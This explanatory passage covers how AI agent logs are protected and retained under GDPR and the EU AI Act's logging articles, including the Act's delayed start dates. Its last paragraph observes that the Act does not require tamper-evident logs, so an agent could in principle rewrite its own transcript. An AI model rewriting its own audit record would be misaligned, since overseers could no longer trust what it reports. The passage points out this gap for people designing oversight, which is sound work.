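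An operator can instead keep the full text but encrypt the sensitive fields with a key that ordinary readers of the log don't have. The agent should also use credentials that expire within hours, so that few of the credentials in an old log still work.

Much of this material is personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, in some cases, erase it on request. A write-once store makes erasure difficult. Organisations can instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be erased. The encrypted record stays in place, so hash chains and signatures still match. Whether this legally counts as erasure depends on the circumstances, including whether anyone else could still decrypt the data.

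### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only repairs software builds would normally not count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act specifies what the records must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their physical features. Those records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

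Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Each party must keep only the logs under its own control, so a deployer may have no duty to keep request logs that only the model's provider holds.

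These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

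None of the three articles requires a log to be tamper-evident or tamper-resistant. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. A regulator might interpret this as covering their logs, but the article doesn't mention hash chains, write-once storage or a separate collector. A provider could plausibly meet the wording of Article 12 with a transcript that the agent can rewrite.
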